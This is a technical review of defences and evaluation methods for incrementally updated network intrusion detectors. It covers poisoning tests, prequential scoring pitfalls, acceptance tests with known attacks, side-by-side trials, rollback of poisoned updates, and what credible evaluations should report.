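For the poisoning test, they altered 10% of the flows in every fifth to twentieth batch. Each altered flow got a wrong label and random noise of at most a tenth of a standard deviation in a fifth of its features. The filter removed up to 90% of these flows and kept accuracy close to its original level. Noise this small barely changes a flow, so the filter probably caught most of them because of the wrong label, a clue that correctly labelled poison lacks.

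The tenth of poisoned flows that the filter misses may still be too many. If one batch of 5,000 in every twenty contains 500 poisoned flows and the filter misses 50, they make up 0.05% of the stream. In Spelter and colleagues' experiment, a tenth of that share was enough to create a backdoor that always worked. The filter's accuracy check is unlikely to detect such a backdoor. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues leave optimised attacks to future work and report drift and poisoning as separate scenarios, although a filter has most trouble telling them apart when they coincide.

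### Comparing the defences

The four tests differ too much for a ranking, but their costs and gaps can be set side by side:

| Defence | Threat in the test | Accuracy lost on clean data | Computing cost | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFN | Random swaps of labels among new attacks | 1 to 5 points of F1 overall, up to about 20 on new attacks | 2 to 11 minutes per update | No attacker |
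| Robust drift detector | Random wrong labels; planted groups of records | Hidden by the robustness measure | An extra network that trains on every batch; no run times reported | No |
| Adversarial training of AdvDA | Evasion by PGD or MalGuise | 0 to 39 points of malware detection | 3 to 77 times the normal update | Yes for PGD; for MalGuise he could query the defended model |
| Hybrid framework | Simulated drift; random noise with wrong labels | Not separated from the effects of drift | 12 to 77 seconds per adaptation, plus a check for each suspicious flow | No |

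An engineer who wants to use one of these defences should repeat its test with an attacker who knows how it works:

- Against NAFN, let nearly identical decoys make up three, four, five and then six of the ten examples. The number at which it starts to delete the genuine attack is more informative than its F1 under random noise.
- Against the robust drift detector, plant a group of flows that grows by a few percent a day. A copy of the stream should contain a real program that spreads at the same pace, since a detector that ignores both has only stopped adapting.
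- Against adversarial training, use an attack that the training left out, and count all the malware missed, including what the detector would have missed anyway.
- Against the hybrid framework, add correctly labelled poison during real drift and keep the rise in error below nine points.

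## Deciding whether an update may go live

Even a detector with these defences can get worse when it updates, so engineers have to check each new version before they rely on it. A detector that changes after every record leaves no time for this. The usual solution is to run two copies. A background copy learns from the traffic, while a live copy stays fixed and raises the alarms. Once a day, for example, engineers freeze the background copy and test it on known attacks. If it passes, they run it beside the live copy for a while before it takes over. These checks delay each update, so the detector loses some of the speed that incremental learning offers.

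### Testing on each record before learning from it

In prequential evaluation, or "test-then-train", the detector classifies each record before learning from it, so a record's label cannot influence its own classification. The score is the share of records classified correctly, often over a window of recent records. In the studies that Miani and colleagues surveyed, the windows held between 100 and 5,000 records.

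A short evaluation window often contains no examples of a rare attack. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack, a window of 1,000 flows contains no attack 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and its detection rate is undefined (0/0). According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026), a class with share p is missing from at most a share δ of windows if each window has about ln(1/δ)/p flows. For this attack and δ = 5%, that is about 30,000 flows. Attacks that come in bursts need longer windows. In one of the paper's simulations, 58% of windows lacked the rare class, although the formula for independent arrivals predicted less than 1%. Software often reports a rate of 0 or 1 for windows without attacks, but Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value.

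Most of the surveyed studies also assume that labels arrive immediately. *When Does Oversampling Help* (2026) describes a more realistic procedure, in which each record waits in a queue with the verdict it received on arrival. When the label arrives, the evaluator scores that old verdict, and the model trains on the record. If the detector let through a theft of 40 megabytes that analysts discover three weeks later, the theft counts as a miss even if the current model would recognise it.

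Analysts also label some flows much more often than others. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 attacks in a day, and analysts check every alert but only 1% of the other flows. On average they find 0.2 of the 20 missed attacks, so the detection rate appears to be 80/80.2, or 99.8%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each labelled flow by the inverse of its chance of being checked, so each missed attack the analysts find counts as 100. But on about four days in five they would find none, so a usable estimate takes weeks.

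Prati and de Faria simulated the opposite bias on NSL-KDD, revealing the labels of all flows that passed but only 10% of those the detector flagged. The apparent detection rate was 24 to 27 percentage points too low, with or without an additional delay. Weighting removed almost all of this error, but it used the exact probability that each flow would be checked, which operators know only if they select flows by a fixed random rule.

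### Splitting recorded data by time

In tests on recorded traffic, a random split between training and test data puts flows from the same attack session on both sides, so the model can recognise the session instead of the attack. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared a random split with one that kept each traffic recording whole. With all features, the random split raised the share of attacks detected from 80.6% to 93.5%.

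Splitting the data by time also shows how well a threshold holds up on later traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained three models on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic in a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and tested them on the rest. It set the thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rates on the later traffic were 1.4% to 1.6%. On a network with ten million benign flows a day, that difference means 40,000 to 60,000 more false alarms daily.

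Splitting the data in time order doesn't by itself prevent leaks between training and test data. The review *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) lists several that remain, such as input windows that span the boundary and feature scaling fitted to the whole dataset. Engineers should therefore divide the data into consecutive periods for training, choosing thresholds and testing, and leave a gap between periods at least as long as the longest window used to compute a feature.

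### A predictor that repeats the last label

A prequential score can be high even if the model has learned nothing about attacks. For example, a predictor could ignore the traffic and always repeat the previous record's true label. If a stream of 100,000 flows is made up of ten runs of 10,000, alternating between benign and attack, this predictor is wrong only at the nine changes (and perhaps on the first flow), so its accuracy is about 99.99%. Yet it would miss the 40-megabyte theft, a single attack flow among benign ones, and then raise a false alarm on the next flow.

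Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, measured the accuracy of simple baselines on public data. On the KDD99 intrusion dataset, always predicting the most common class gives 60% accuracy, and repeating the previous record's label gives 99%. On the Australian electricity price data that Gama and colleagues used to test DDM, repeating the previous label gives 85.3%, and only 6 of 16 published results for adaptive classifiers were better.

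Bifet and colleagues propose a score that takes this into account:

κ⁺ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the classifier's accuracy and pₑ that of the predictor that repeats the last label. On KDD99, a detector with 99.5% accuracy has a κ⁺ of 0.5, and one with 98% has a κ⁺ of −1. The predictor is only a yardstick, since no real network supplies the true label of each flow before the next one arrives.

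Long runs of one label can also make a drift detector look useful. Žliobaitė (2013) warns that on such data even random drift alarms may raise accuracy (*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*). A model that restarts after an alarm learns only from the latest records, which mostly share one label, so it starts to behave like a predictor that repeats the last label.

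### A report of 100% accuracy

Kassymov and Zhukabayeva (2026), in *Adaptive Real-Time Network Intrusion Detection System*, report that a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree maintained 100% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 while an ordinary Hoeffding tree fell to 96.5%. They ran a prequential test on 250,000 records with a window of 1,000 and published these checkpoints:

| Records processed | Ordinary tree: accuracy | Adaptive tree: accuracy | Ordinary tree: ROC area | Adaptive tree: ROC area |
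|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 150,000 | 88.5% | 87.2% | 0.810 | 0.752 |
| 200,000 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 250,000 | 96.5% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If a window contains both attacks and benign flows, a model that classifies every flow correctly ranks every attack above every benign flow, so its area under the ROC curve (AUC) must be 1. An AUC of 0.500 reported with 100% accuracy therefore almost certainly means that the window contained only one class and the software substituted 0.5 for the undefined AUC.

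Such windows would be practically impossible if the records came in random order. Even if only 5% of records were attacks, the probability that 1,000 random records were all benign would be about 5 × 10⁻²³. The stream must therefore contain long runs of one class. In these runs, the predictor that repeats the last label would also score 100%, or 99.9% if the run began with the window.

The ordinary tree made more mistakes in the last two windows, with 4 and 35 errors. But at the only checkpoint that apparently contained both classes, the adaptive tree was worse on both measures. Kassymov and Zhukabayeva also tried three sensitivity settings for the adaptive tree on this stream and reported the best, so they used the test data to choose the model. The results don't establish that the adaptive tree detects attacks better. For comparison, the best batch models in *From Flows to Words* (2025)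 reached 95% accuracy on the official test file of UNSW-NB15.

### False alarms among a million flows

Accuracy is also a poor criterion for accepting an update because attacks are so rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of benign flows produces

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts and 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

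At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one alert in eleven is real. If an update doubles that rate to 0.2%, the detector raises about 2,000 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 21 is real. Five analysts who each check 200 flows a day could handle most of the alerts before the update, but fewer than half afterwards.

Accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. Engineers should therefore set the limit as a number of false alarms per day. This detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real.

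### An acceptance test with known attacks

To check that a candidate still recognises old attacks, engineers need a protected set of them that nobody uses for training, tuning or choosing thresholds. If the candidate misses a share p of such attacks, it catches n independent ones without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this probability is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a detector has no misses in 300 independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in n trials, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

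Independent trials are hard to get. Flows from one password-guessing session are nearly identical, so the detector tends to catch all of them or none. If the 300 flows came from ten such sessions, the test would have only ten trials, and the limit would be 26%. Each type of attack also needs its own trials, since catching 300 port scans is no evidence that the detector can catch data theft.

Frequent updates also weaken the test. A candidate that misses 1% of attacks still passes about one time in twenty, so a system that tests a new candidate like this every day on fresh attacks would accept one about every three weeks. If engineers reuse the same 300 attacks, they gradually select models that suit those records. They should add new attacks regularly and keep a second set for occasional checks.

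The test should also list the negative flips among these attacks, which *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls "security regression". Engineers may decide that certain attacks, such as a worm that once shut down the company, must never appear on this list.

### Comparing each version with a fixed reference

Suppose each update lowers the detection rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the rule allows a loss of up to 0.5 points compared with the previous version. Every update passes, but after 50 updates the detection rate has fallen by 10 points, for example from 99% to 89%. With daily updates, this takes about seven weeks. An attacker could cause this decline by poisoning the detector slowly.

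The remedy is to also compare each candidate with a fixed reference snapshot. If each update loses 0.2 points and the total loss may not exceed one point, the sixth update fails. A fixed reference also makes small losses easier to see as they add up. On 1,000 test attacks, a loss of 0.2 points is two attacks, which could be chance, but a loss of ten points is 100 attacks.

A reference that is updated along with the model doesn't offer this protection. The system in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) compares the importance of each feature in new traffic with a stored profile. After each adaptation, it replaces the profile with one from the updated model. This is sensible for detecting the next drift, but if the model learned from poisoned data during the adaptation, the effects of the poison become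 part of the new profile and count as normal.

After a year of drift, however, a fixed reference may raise so many false alarms on current traffic that almost any candidate looks better. Engineers should therefore use it mainly to check detection of the protected attacks, and compare the candidate's false alarms on recent traffic with the live model's. When they replace the reference, they should carry over the detection loss measured so far. Otherwise the measured loss restarts at zero and the slow decline can continue.

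### Running the old and new models side by side

A candidate that passes these tests then runs beside the live model on the same traffic. Both models classify every flow, but only the live model's verdicts are acted on. Analysts concentrate on the flows where the two disagree. If the models disagree on 0.02% of ten million daily flows, that makes 2,000 disagreements a day, and a random sample of 200 shows fairly well which model is right more often. The sample has to include flows that only the candidate flagged, because otherwise nobody would confirm the attacks that the live model missed.

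The candidate must not learn during the trial, or the version that goes live will differ from the one that engineers tested. It also needs its own feature scaling, since Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that scaling built for the predecessor put new models at a disadvantage. A week is a reasonable minimum for the trial because it covers working days and a weekend. Urgent updates may justify a shorter trial, with more analysts checking the disagreements.

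Engineers can test the procedure on a stream where they know when drift begins. *A Concept Drift Stream Generator for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) creates such streams by grouping similar flows from CICIDS2017 and introducing some groups only after a chosen point. In one stream, a random forest that never updated had an F1 above 0.9 before the drift and only slightly above 0.5 afterwards. A candidate that has learned the new traffic should clearly beat this frozen model. The procedure's limits are too strict if they reject such a candidate.

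After the switch, the old model should keep running in the background for some days, so that it can take over again within seconds.

### Undoing an update

Engineers should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as a missed attack from the protected list, an hour with too many false alerts, or evidence that an intruder supplied training data. The snapshot they restore has to include everything that affects the verdicts and later updates: the model, the feature scaling, the alarm threshold and the state of the drift detector.

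Restoring the model is not enough if the stored data remain poisoned. If a theft labelled benign is still in the replay buffer, and each update draws a tenth of the buffer every minute as in the earlier example, there is a 90% chance that the restored model will train on the theft again within 22 minutes. A complete rollback therefore takes several steps:

1. Stop all updates, and preserve the current model and data for the investigation.
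2. Find out when the first bad record entered training, and restore a snapshot from before that time.
3. Remove the bad records from the replay buffer, the clean set and any stored training data. Discard the pseudo-labels that the affected model assigned, because they may be wrong too.
4. Train again on the remaining records since the snapshot.
5. Repeat the acceptance test and the comparison with the reference before the model goes live.

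The second step requires old snapshots. If the median time to detect an intrusion is 200 days, a year of snapshots goes back far enough for only about 72% of intrusions. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since daily snapshots of 200 megabytes each add up to 73 gigabytes a year.

### What these checks miss

The most serious gap is that these checks can miss a backdoor whose pattern doesn't occur in the test set. A candidate with such a backdoor can catch all 300 known attacks, raise no additional false alarms and agree with the old model throughout the trial, because nobody sends an attack with the pattern until the candidate is live. Adding more test attacks without the pattern doesn't help, and the reference comparison doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

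Engineers can search for some backdoors by altering the protected attacks. With 20 features and ten possible values for each, there are 19,000 ways to set two features. Trying each on 300 attacks takes 5.7 million classifications, fewer than a detector on a busy network makes in a day. If one setting makes many attacks pass the candidate but not the reference, the update needs investigation. But setting three features takes 342 million classifications, and many of the altered rows would describe impossible flows. The search also fails if the reference already contains the backdoor.

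The checks can't measure detection of attacks that nobody has recorded. Errors in the test labels also distort the results, so a theft that analysts labeled benign counts as a false alarm when a better model flags it.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- How the experimenters separated training and test data, by time and by recording, and which data they used to choose settings.
- When labels arrived, which records received one, and how the labels define an attack. In *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), the same alarms from one host-based detector had a precision of 0.944 with one set of labels and below 0.001 with another.
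- The scores of a frozen copy of the model, of a predictor that repeats the last label, and of one that always gives the most common answer.
- The number of attacks and benign flows in each test window, with no score where a class is missing.
- Missed attacks by type, and false alerts per day at a realistic share of attacks.
- Losses compared with both the previous version and a fixed reference, including attacks that only the older model caught.
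- The poisoning and evasion methods tested, each with an unpoisoned control, and the time a full rollback took, including the cleaning of stored data.
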